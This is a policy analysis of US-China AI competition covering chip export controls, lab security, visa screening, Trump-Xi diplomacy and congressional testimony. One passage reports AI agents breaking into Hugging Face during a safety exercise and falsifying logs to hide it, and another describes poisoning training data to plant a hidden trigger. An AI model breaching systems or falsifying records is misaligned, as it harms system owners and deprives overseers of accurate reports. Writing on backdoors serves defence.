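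If the company instead shared the method with only the 30 people who needed it, chosen without regard to nationality, the expected number of leakers with access would fall from two to 0.06, and nobody would lose a job. The company could then thoroughly check all 30, including the American citizens, since a foreign intelligence service can bribe them too. Simon accepts nationality as one factor in assessing risk but not as a sufficient reason to exclude someone, and he wants stricter controls on sensitive work. Much of what he and the supporters of screening want could therefore coexist.

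## What the diplomatic record shows

The United States can change its lab security, chip rules and visa checks without asking China, but an agreement requires both governments. Trump and Xi discussed AI at each of their three meetings between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Both governments published the main results of the September meeting in nearly the same words. The source for the best-known result of the November meeting is an American official's television interview.

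### From Geneva to Washington

In San Francisco in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi first agreed to hold official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, according to an account from Fudan University. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes how China's foreign ministry put its North America department in charge and treated the talks partly as a way to steady relations. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated them more as a national security matter. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but by then the direct talks on AI safety had stopped. The newsletter AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* describes a two-year freeze, which Trump and Xi promised to end in Beijing in May 2026.

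China's foreign ministry confirmed that promise in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but the two governments attached different meanings to the summit as a whole. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared their accounts and found that, although both used the phrase "strategic stability", Washington was promoting deals while Beijing was promoting a doctrine.

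Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first AI talks of the new series in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on a formal dialogue and a hotline, and that he wanted protocols for runaway AI agents and for attacks by non-state groups, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry placed the talks within the regular trade consultations. The same officials therefore handle AI safety, tariffs and rare earths, which makes it easy to trade concessions between them.

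Xi visited Washington a few days later. The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for SI incidents. China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which otherwise differ mainly in timing: the White House said the next exchange would occur by November, and Beijing said in November. The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers. Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

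The channel was little more than an intention. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House didn't say when the channel would start, what would count as an incident or what information the two countries would share.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the talks were still due, and nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports.

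Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

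The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. According to Rediff (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* quotes a similar line from the Chinese readout, which doesn't mention military decisions. The Chinese account doesn't contradict Bessent, but it describes what Xi proposed rather than what the two men agreed.

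That day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The lack of a similar text on AI may mean that officials hadn't settled the wording, or that one side didn't want to be bound by it.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Status |
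|---|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue on AI (September) | Next exchange by November | Next exchange in November | Both governments published it |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | To be established | To be established | Both governments published it, without details |
| The term "super intelligence" (September) | Both leaders agreed to use it | China respects the American wording | Accounts differ |
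| Humans in military decisions (November) | Agreed, according to Bessent | Xi called for AI to stay under human control | No written agreement released |
| Safety rules (November) | "Joint guardrails", according to Trump | Xi called for joint work on security risks | No text or list of rules |

The last row comes from a 20 November press conference described in *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Trump had also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

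It isn't clear whether the dialogue met as a separate body in November. The two presidents discussed its subject in person, and some officials may have talked too, but neither government appears to have announced a session or published anything from one. There is no public sign that the two countries have exchanged the testing methods Bessent mentioned or put the channel into operation. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. They have extended their trade truce by only two months from 10 November, so they will again have to divide their time between AI and tariffs.

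Six months of summits show that the two governments can agree on procedures while they compete. Neither has clearly promised to give up something it values, so the summits can't show whether either would keep such a promise. They also reveal little about why Chinese models improve, because Xi would have had a reason to go to Washington in either case. China would want talks to head off new controls if it depended on American chips, and it might want them to steady relations and influence global rules if it did its own research.

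### How the causes of Chinese progress change the value of a deal

An incident channel is useful whether Chinese AI progress comes from theft, copying or invention. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that it wasn't an attack. The cause does matter for more ambitious agreements, in which both countries would limit what they train or how fast they proceed.

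One argument for such limits is that if Chinese developers can keep pace through their own work, export controls and secrecy will not delay them much, and only an agreement can slow both countries. The other is that if Chinese developers need American chips or secrets, the United States can restrict access to them further and wait for better terms.

#### What a lead can buy

A common justification for keeping a lead is that it gives American companies time to make their models safe. But they get that time only if they slow down. Suppose the United States leads by L months, its companies slow to a fraction s of their normal pace, and China continues at full speed. The lead then shrinks by 1 − s months every month, and China catches up after

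time until China catches up = L / (1 − s)

If American companies slow to half speed, a seven-month lead lasts 14 months. They make seven months' worth of ordinary progress in that time, which gives them seven extra months for safety work. A milder slowdown spreads the same seven extra months over a longer period, but companies that don't slow down get no extra time.

Copying changes the calculation, because a slower American frontier gives Chinese companies less to copy. Let c be the share of Chinese progress that rises and falls with the American pace. The extra time for safety is then

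extra months = L / (1 − c)

| Share of Chinese progress that follows the American pace | Extra months from a 3-month lead | From a 7-month lead | From a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| 25% | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 50% | 6 | 14 | 24 |
| 80% | 15 | 35 | 60 |

The three leads correspond to a low recent estimate, Epoch AI's average and the minimum Trump claims. The shares are invented, and c would probably fall during a long slowdown as Chinese companies ran out of American methods to learn and did more of their own research.

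The table supports the argument that agreed limits are more valuable if China mostly invents, though for a slightly different reason from the usual one. If China mostly copies, its progress slows when American progress does, so the United States can slow down alone at little risk. If China mostly invents, each month of an American slowdown takes a month off the American lead, and a slowdown longer than the lead requires China to slow down too. People who think China mainly copies should therefore be less afraid of an American slowdown than people who think it mainly invents, but in public debate those who stress theft are often the keenest to race.

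Dependence on chips works differently because an American slowdown doesn't reduce the number of chips Chinese companies already have, so it doesn't raise c. But chip controls can lengthen L. In the earlier example, halving China's chips added 3.1 months, which would extend the seven-month lead to 10.1 months. At half speed, the lead would then last 20 months instead of 14.

A lead also makes an agreement less risky for the United States. Suppose both countries promise to develop AI at half speed and China secretly continues at full speed. With a seven-month lead, the United States would have 14 months to discover this before China caught up. With a three-month lead, it would have only six. Policies that preserve a lead can therefore complement diplomacy, provided the United States is willing to use the lead as a safety margin for an agreement.

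Beijing has less reason to want such a deal, because equal slowdowns would leave it in second place. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates talks on cooperation. He suspects the modest September results were close to the most the relationship would allow.

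#### Trump's lead and Xi's cooperation

Trump draws the opposite conclusion from the American lead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he said after the September summit, "We're leading by at least a year, maybe a year and a half," and added that some people said two years. Even one year is longer than any recently measured gap. He may have been counting models that companies had not released. Scaling01's projection that China would need 11 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview is close to his lower figure.

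He also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to open its technology to China. At APEC he went further, saying his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). This is consistent with his support for "moderate regulations" if he means rules that Washington controls itself or agrees on with Beijing alone. But if nobody is willing to reduce a one-year lead, it would not provide any of the 12 months in the table.

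Bessent argues that Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence is for American labs to stay at the frontier, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is a fair answer to the claim that a lead is worthless without a slowdown, because American defenders can use a stronger model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. But the lead doesn't reduce the danger that the strongest American model might get out of control, since without a slowdown nobody gets extra time to study that model.

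Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are mainly concerned with that danger in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that a race could end in a Chinese victory, a war or humanity's loss of control over AI, and that an American victory would prevent only the first. They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and recommend that the United States improve safety both alone and with others. If they are right about China, an American slowdown is less dangerous than the table suggests. But Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier, so Washington couldn't safely assume they would stop there.

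Xi has repeatedly called for cooperation. In July he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposed in October that China and the United States discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Beijing also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, its foreign ministry said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

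Xi has offered little that would limit Chinese AI. His proposals emphasise open-source models and help for developing countries, which would spread Chinese technology as well as American. Openness generally helps the country in second place more than the leader, which has more reason to refuse it. Xi may also sincerely worry about losing control of AI, but he hasn't said in his speeches what he would give up to prevent it.

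#### Amodei's proposal to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Indian news agency ANI, he proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would do the same as Anthropic on evaluators.

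The proposals depend on the lead over China to very different degrees. Evaluators inside a company need hardly slow it down. Coordinated pacing among American companies would use up the lead at the rates in the table unless Chinese companies slowed down too. Only global cooperation could extend a slowdown past the point where the lead runs out, and it would require Beijing to accept limits on companies that are trying to catch up. Chip controls could allow more time for coordinated pacing but make global cooperation harder to negotiate.

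China's foreign ministry rejected the American companies' calls for a slowdown and warned against spreading panic, according to 观察者网's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), a Chinese report based on Axios. The Trump administration had already rejected the calls. Bessent said the labs could slow down whenever they liked. That leaves any company that goes first at a disadvantage, because its American rivals would overtake it long before its Chinese ones did.

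### Chip controls in the negotiations

Washington can use chip rules as leverage with Beijing. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) says one Chinese aim at the May summit was to forestall new tariffs and export controls. How much leverage the rules provide depends on which chips are on offer. Washington already allows sales of the H200 under licence, and Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them, so offering more is unlikely to win much in return. Blackwell chips and rented computing power would be more attractive, since Chinese developers have gone to considerable trouble to get both.

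Washington can't take back a chip after China has imported it, so it would lose that leverage on delivery. It can end a rental licence at short notice, which makes rentals a safer concession for Washington but a less valuable one for Beijing. A Chinese company that planned its next model around rented chips in Malaysia could lose access to them if the current president or the next one revoked the licence.

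Beijing has good reasons to doubt that Washington would keep a deal on chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes American chip policy as erratic. Trump scrapped Biden's main rule on worldwide chip exports in May 2025 and later relaxed the limits on the H200, while members of Congress pushed to tighten the controls. Even if Trump kept his word, Congress might overturn the deal. The more China depends on American chips, the more it would lose if that happened. Its dependence therefore gives Beijing a reason to build its own chips before signing a lasting agreement, even as it gives the United States leverage.

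AI companies' secrets are even worse to bargain with, because the companies own them and Washington can't take back a method that a Chinese researcher has learned. Washington could offer to tolerate some distillation, but American companies would strongly object.

Chatham House doubts that chips give the United States much leverage, because developers make up for shortages with better algorithms and smugglers evade the rules. But DeepSeek, its example of adaptation, apparently still used Blackwell chips. The best time to trade a chip concession is while China still needs it. Washington can wait if Bessent is right that Chinese chips are "many years behind", but if Chinese chipmakers are catching up quickly, it should bargain soon or accept that it will never get an agreement in return for easing the controls.

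Export controls can also make talks harder. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Tsinghua University scholar Xiao Qian argues that treating AI mainly as a security matter complicates cooperation while making dialogue on military AI more urgent. Accusations of theft have a similar effect. In the weeks before the May summit, the White House accused Chinese organisations of stealing American AI on an "industrial scale", according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In *AI for Good*, the state-run People's Daily Online later complained that Americans were erecting barriers to the cooperation the presidents had agreed on.

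The November rule on rented computing power is the closest thing to a test of whether chip controls make diplomacy impossible. The Commerce Department issued it as Trump was setting out to meet Xi, and it took effect on the day they met. Xi neither cancelled the meeting nor refused to discuss AI, so the controls did not prevent talks on this occasion.

It is harder to say whether the rule helped. Washington often announces technology measures before meetings with Beijing, and Bessent's department, which leads the talks, helped write this one, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. That is consistent with using the rule as deliberate leverage. But the Commerce Department was also under pressure over reports that it had overlooked chip smuggling, which would explain the timing even if it had nothing to do with Xi. Bessent said afterwards that the controls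 would stay, and neither government has described a Chinese concession in return for relaxing them. For now the rule looks more like an ordinary restriction than a bargaining offer, though its case-by-case licences give Trump something to offer in Miami.

### Secrecy and verification

Strict lab security can make an agreement harder to check. Even an incident report may reveal what a company wants to hide, such as what an unreleased model can do, what it was doing and which safeguard failed. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

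The July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face shows how much might have to be disclosed. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke in during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide the intrusion. If they had broken into a Chinese company, the Chinese government would have wanted proof that nobody in the US government had ordered it. The best proof would probably have been the agents' instructions and records, which could also have exposed OpenAI's testing methods.

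Open-weight models raise another difficulty, because a company that has released a model's weights may not know who is running it. A company that runs its own model can see an incident and switch the model off. Bessent said before the September talks that he expected them to cover both open-weight and closed models. That is sensible, because a channel that relied on developers' own records would miss much of what people do with Chinese models.

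A limit on training would need much more checking than a hotline, but some of it is compatible with secrecy. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and measure its electricity use without reading any code. In China's case, they would also have to find smuggled chips and identify the real users of rented ones. BIS needs the same information to enforce export controls.

Methods could still improve under an agreement that limited only chips. If both countries froze their compute and efficiency kept growing threefold a year, they would still progress at about 41% of the pace they would reach if compute also grew fivefold a year (ln 3 / ln 15). A shortage of chips for experiments would slow the search for new methods and lower that figure somewhat. Better methods would then be the main way to get ahead, so stealing them would become more tempting. An agreement to limit compute would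 therefore make lab security more important and increase the value of the secrets that inspectors must not see.

The understanding on military decisions would be harder still to verify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or which military actions count as major. No outside inspector could confirm that a Chinese or American commander will make the decision in a war, since either army could secretly change the software. A human may also approve whatever the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports the understanding, warned VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on its recommendations unless the two countries define which decisions humans must make.

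## How experts rank the four policies

In 2026, several committees in Washington asked outside experts about Chinese AI, and the experts disagreed about why it is improving. Their written recommendations on lab security are mostly similar despite this disagreement, but even experts who give much the same explanation for China's progress disagree about chip policy.

### Different explanations, similar advice on security

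In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) puts more weight on theft and copying than any other expert does. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee in April that weaknesses in capital, talent and chips force China to compete by illegitimate means. He wants Congress to let the Pentagon set minimum security standards for all large American AI developers, including those that sell nothing to the military. Under his plan, the National Security Agency (NSA) would help organise a task force against distillation and stage mock attacks on companies that volunteer.

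These recommendations follow from Mahmood's explanation, but his evidence for it is weak. He treats the steady gap between American and Chinese models as a sign of distillation, although a steady gap is consistent with every explanation. He also relies on Linwei Ding's conviction for economic espionage, which the judge threw out four months later. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI, and he suggests that Congress ask the intelligence agencies for a formal assessment of what drives Chinese progress. That request is sensible, but odd given that he had just told Congress what drives it.

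His best argument for security doesn't depend on the answer. An attacker can plant manipulated text in the data a developer collects, so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a hidden trigger. He cites experiments in which 250 planted documents were enough to do this to models with 13 billion parameters, and the number needed didn't rise with model size. A spy inside an American company could therefore sabotage its models even if China had nothing to learn from them.

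Toner, who leads Georgetown's CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, gives nearly the opposite explanation. She thinks several other factors, some of them legitimate, matter at least as much as distillation, but she still puts lab security first. She says the government should share intelligence about attackers with AI companies and process their employees' security clearances faster. She would also remove legal obstacles to vetting and monitoring staff, since state employment law may discourage both.

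Because know-how can reach China by many routes, she opposes security measures that deal only with distillation. Such measures could restrict how American companies sell their products or divert staff from detecting cyberattacks. She gives the example of Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Hackers took four terabytes of its data in the spring of 2026, and no filter on Claude's or ChatGPT's customers would have stopped them.

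Her CSET colleague Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, leaves the causal question open. He told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Chinese systems are impressively capable, however much of that comes from theft. He also thinks China has mixed motives, since Beijing blocks American AI services and favours domestic chips while Chinese companies copy the models and smuggle the chips. His recommendations are broad, which makes sense for someone who doesn't know which route matters most: mandatory security standards for companies big enough to afford them, more money for BIS, technology that reports a chip's location, and easier visas.

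Lohn also wants Congress to demand security assurances before it gives AI companies public money, energy and water infrastructure, or relief from regulation. Unlike a voluntary standard, this would give companies a commercial reason to accept the cost of security.

### Similar explanations, different advice on chips

The most thorough case for putting chip controls first is *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's (2026) June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank in Washington, argues that China has world-class engineers, enormous energy resources and sophisticated companies, which leaves compute as the weakness the United States can exploit. He gives particular priority to chipmaking machines because they determine whether China can eventually do without American chips. He supports six bills that cover, among other things, chip sales,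 chipmaking machines, rented chips and smuggling.

This ranking follows closely from his explanation, but he makes no recommendations about visas or about talks with Beijing. He gives an example of chip controls and diplomacy interfering with each other. In 2025 the Commerce Department tried to extend its blacklist automatically to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted company, but the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation.

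*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (Chan, 2026), by a fellow at the Brookings Institution, also describes talented Chinese developers who are short of chips. Chan attributes their progress to efficient methods, smuggled and rented chips, distillation and other factors. He would keep the controls on advanced chips and machines but put most of America's effort into three things outside the four policies: electricity for data centres, American open-weight models and computing power for university researchers.

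Someone could accept all of Chan's explanation but reject this ranking and conclude, as Feith does, that Washington should make the shortage worse. Chan also bases his advice on his beliefs that the controls have sped up China's own chip industry and that China is competing on efficient models, wide adoption and robots as well as on building the strongest model.

The sharpest critics of export controls in this group are Alvin Graylin, a technology scholar at Stanford, and Jon Rosenwasser, a former intelligence budget official. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), they argue that denying access to technology can't stop the spread of frontier AI and may speed it up. They want the United States to keep its models open to the world, regulate AI at home and cooperate with other countries where interests overlap. They report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under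 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument works best against the June order that denied foreigners access to Anthropic's most advanced models. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders, and customers who lose one model can often switch to another. The argument is weaker against chip controls, because a developer who loses access to Blackwell chips may have no good replacement. Graylin and Rosenwasser also say the capability gap narrowed under chip controls, but that doesn't show how large the gap would have been without them. Heavy use of a cheap model also doesn't show that it is as capable as an expensive one. They don't recommend lifting the chip controls.

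### What the companies want

Anthropic is close to Feith's position. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, an interview recorded in September 2025, the company's head of national security policy said that China has very talented engineers, power and capital, so hardware is America's advantage for the next several years, and "we shouldn't try to make this a close race". Dario Amodei also opposes selling China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

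Anthropic has a commercial interest in this because it competes with Chinese developers and, as a large buyer of computing power, could gain if fewer chips went to China. As Mahmood notes, Anthropic and OpenAI have also asked the government for help against distillation. That help would protect their revenue partly at public expense.

Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips and wants to keep selling them. He warned House members on 1 December that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market from which to expand abroad, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*. Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told senators that the world's AI should run on American technology and that the United States should get the best chips first and have more of them than any other country. He accepts that national security must set limits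 on sales.

Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). Nvidia's top lawyer also collected comments from Chinese customers (Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others) on the planned conditions for H200 sales, then presented the companies' position to American officials, according to a House committee's summary of his testimony cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026).

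| Who | Explanation of Chinese progress | Puts first | Opposes or warns against | Does the ranking follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | Several causes, including real innovation | Broad lab security | Measures aimed only at distillation; anti-immigrant vetting | Yes, for the kind of security; she doesn't rank the other policies |
| Mahmood | Theft and distillation | Security standards and an anti-distillation task force | Leaving defence to companies alone | Yes, though China's chip shortage would support export controls too |
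| Lohn | Many routes, with their shares left open | Security standards, plus chip enforcement and visas | Public support without security assurances | Yes, as a hedge |
| Feith | Capable developers using American chips and distillation | Controls on chips and chipmaking machines | Selling advanced chips to China | Yes |
| Chan | Efficiency under a chip shortage, with help from other sources | Energy, open models and research computing | Relying on controls in place of a wider AI policy | Only with his view that there are several races |
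| Graylin and Rosenwasser | Adaptation that controls encouraged | Open access, domestic regulation and cooperation | Export controls on AI models | For models, yes; less clearly for chips |
| Anthropic | Strong talent held back by hardware | Controls on chips and chipmaking machines | Selling powerful chips to China | Yes, if a larger lead is worth the cost |
| Nvidia | Chinese chipmakers gain from a protected market | Chip sales within security limits | A ban on all sales | Only if Chinese chipmakers can fill the gap |

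### Six cruxes

#### How soon would China reinvent a protected method?

How much lab security would slow China depends largely on how long Chinese developers would take to discover the same secrets themselves, but none of these experts estimates that time. Mahmood comes closest, saying that stolen secrets could let Chinese developers skip years of American research. Toner's and Chan's accounts of innovative Chinese researchers suggest a shorter time. At the growth rates used earlier, security that delayed every secret by two years would add 9.7 months to the American lead, while a two-month delay would add 0.8 months.

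Toner can support strong security even if the true figure is close to two months, because she considers model weights the most important thing to protect. Aschenbrenner's claim that secrets matter more than chips holds only if the figure is much closer to Mahmood's.

#### Can the United States enforce chip controls?

Feith cites an estimate that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power. In the earlier model, removing that third would add 1.8 months to the lead, provided Chinese companies couldn't replace the chips. The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, doubts in *Beyond Chips* that officials can track chips on the necessary scale. It concludes that controls can slow China but not stop it, as was the case with the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.

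Nobody seriously disputes the chip smuggling any more. Huang used to say there was no evidence of it, but on 3 December he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He now says no company can stop it alone.

Export-control enforcement could still improve in basic ways. Gregory Allen, who now runs a technology analysis firm, spoke to Nvidia's export-control executives in 2025. He says they admitted they hadn't read news reports about smugglers' methods (NPR, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*, 2026). Nvidia has since announced that customers will have to run software that tracks its products' location, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress's Jensen Huang Hearings* (2026).

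But better enforcement wouldn't affect licensed sales. The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times. Beijing restricted purchases of the H200, and Nvidia has stopped shipping it to China, so many of these chips may never have arrived.

#### Will Chinese chips soon be good enough?

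Feith and Chan seem to contradict each other. Feith cites Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips. Chan says Chinese chips took 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, up from less than 10% before 2023.

Both can be right. Chan reports that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026. Feith says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, so Huawei's output would equal about 94,000 to 150,000 of Nvidia's best chips, within the Institute for Progress range. Chinese chipmakers have a large share of a market that export controls have closed to Nvidia's best products.

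The two experts differ more about the future. Chan cites Chinese factories' plans to make five times as many advanced chips within one to two years, while Feith expects Nvidia's chips to be up to 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027. If Huawei made five times as many chips and each were a seventeenth as powerful as Nvidia's best, its output would equal about 220,000 of those Nvidia chips. That would be substantial for China but far less than the millions that American companies produce.

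Some Chinese experts are also cautious. Analysts in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) are confident about running finished models on domestic chips. But one of them, Xiang Ligang, says the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, remain a bottleneck. He expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to last for "quite some time". Global Times is a state newspaper with an incentive to sound more confident, so his caution supports Feith's view of the next few years fairly well.

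#### Does security slow American developers more than Chinese ones?

Mahmood, Toner and Lohn all want stronger security, but none of them estimates how much research would be lost as a result. Most of what they propose, such as sharing intelligence and testing defences, should have little effect on research. The Pentagon standards Mahmood proposes could be an exception, because depending on how the Pentagon wrote them, they might resemble either ordinary good practice or the sealed facilities of RAND's highest security levels.

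The June access order could have done far more harm because as much as 70% of the technical staff at leading American companies are foreign-born, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Some of those employees are now citizens, however.

#### Does screening drive away more talent than it protects?

Mahmood is the most worried about insiders, because so many researchers at American companies come from China and could face pressure from its intelligence services, but he doesn't propose excluding them. Toner wants to identify the few people who shouldn't see sensitive secrets instead of imposing broad anti-immigrant measures. Lohn wants the United States to be more welcoming so that foreign researchers stay. Lawmakers and experts at Mahmood's hearing warned that American immigration and research policies could hinder innovation, Quaggin (2026) reported for the South China Morning Post.

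Nobody in this group argues for a broad ban on Chinese researchers, and the Quincy Institute's brief also opposes one. The remaining dispute is over how closely companies should watch the people who know the most valuable secrets.

#### Does a lead of months matter?

Chhabra told ChinaTalk that Anthropic expected AI to become transformative within about three years. If so, a few months could decide which country gets transformative AI first. Graylin and Rosenwasser compare AI to electricity and expect countries to benefit according to how widely and safely they use it. On that view, a seven-month lead at the frontier is worth much less.

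Lohn raises a problem that neither side addresses. American models already find software flaws faster than people can repair them. When a company publishes a repair, attackers can study it to identify the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed the repair. An American lead in finding flaws could therefore give China new hacking tools, unless defenders also get much faster at installing repairs. This weakens Bessent's argument that staying at the frontier is the best defence against Chinese cyberattacks.

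### Facts and values

In principle, better data could settle most of the first five cruxes. The sixth is partly about values. Chhabra and Chan both describe skilled Chinese developers who lack hardware, but they disagree about how much the United States should sacrifice to stay ahead. Chhabra accepts some harm to civilian trade to keep useful technology from a military rival. Chan gives more weight to spreading the benefits of AI and to working with Beijing on shared risks. They might disagree even if they both expected transformative AI in the same year.

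Feith and Huang both want American technology to dominate world markets. They disagree mainly about the facts. Huang thinks a ban would help Huawei grow into a global competitor, while Feith thinks sales would help Chinese companies build better models and cloud services and export them. Graylin and Rosenwasser care more than either about openness and the trust of other countries.

Being tough on China also doesn't always mean opposing regulation. Amodei wants strict chip controls, but he has also proposed slowing frontier AI development and, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, endorsed binding tests before companies release powerful models. Feith agrees with him about chips but prefers light regulation at home.

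Some disagreements come from different readings of the same fact, such as Beijing's resistance to H200 purchases. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that China isn't rushing towards human-level AI, because if it were, it would take the better American chip. Lohn thinks Beijing is accepting a shortage to support domestic chipmakers. Feith agrees that this may be one motive, but suspects that some Chinese buyers are waiting for Blackwells or already getting better chips through smuggling and rental. Signs of Blackwell use in Chinese models support Feith's explanation of the developers' behaviour, though Beijing may still have the priorities Lohn describes.

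People with opposite explanations of Chinese progress also agree on quite a lot. Toner and Mahmood both want to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, share information about attacks and learn more about how Chinese companies acquire American technology. They also both want to strengthen CAISI. Mahmood says it had received only $30 million in total since 2023, and he suggests $50 million to $100 million a year. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that spy agencies should devote more resources to protecting American AI, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). These measures are cheap by the industry's standards, and they make sense whether theft explains a tenth of Chinese progress or most of it.

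### How much weight testimony deserves

Committees choose both the witnesses and the subject of a hearing, so the number of witnesses who favour a policy is not evidence for it. The title of Mahmood and Chan's hearing, House Select Committee on China's *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* (2026), already points to theft as a cause of Chinese AI progress. The committee published its own findings the same day, in House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). Toner spoke at a hearing with a similar title, Senate Judiciary Committee's *Stealth Stealing* (2026).

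When a committee invites experts to discuss theft, they will mostly propose remedies for theft. Feith's committee handles export controls, and he talked mainly about those. None of the six written recommendations from outside the companies compares all four policies, so even together they can't provide an overall ranking.

A witness who departs from the committee's framing deserves more attention. Chan and Toner both testified at hearings about theft, and both said that theft and distillation don't fully explain Chinese progress. *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026), from Chan's hearing, describes legal as well as illegal ways China acquires American AI technology. The Coalition for Prosperous America, an advocacy group, also noticed the mismatch between the framing and the testimony. It headed its account, *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*, with the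 remark that the witnesses had focused on "more obvious problems".

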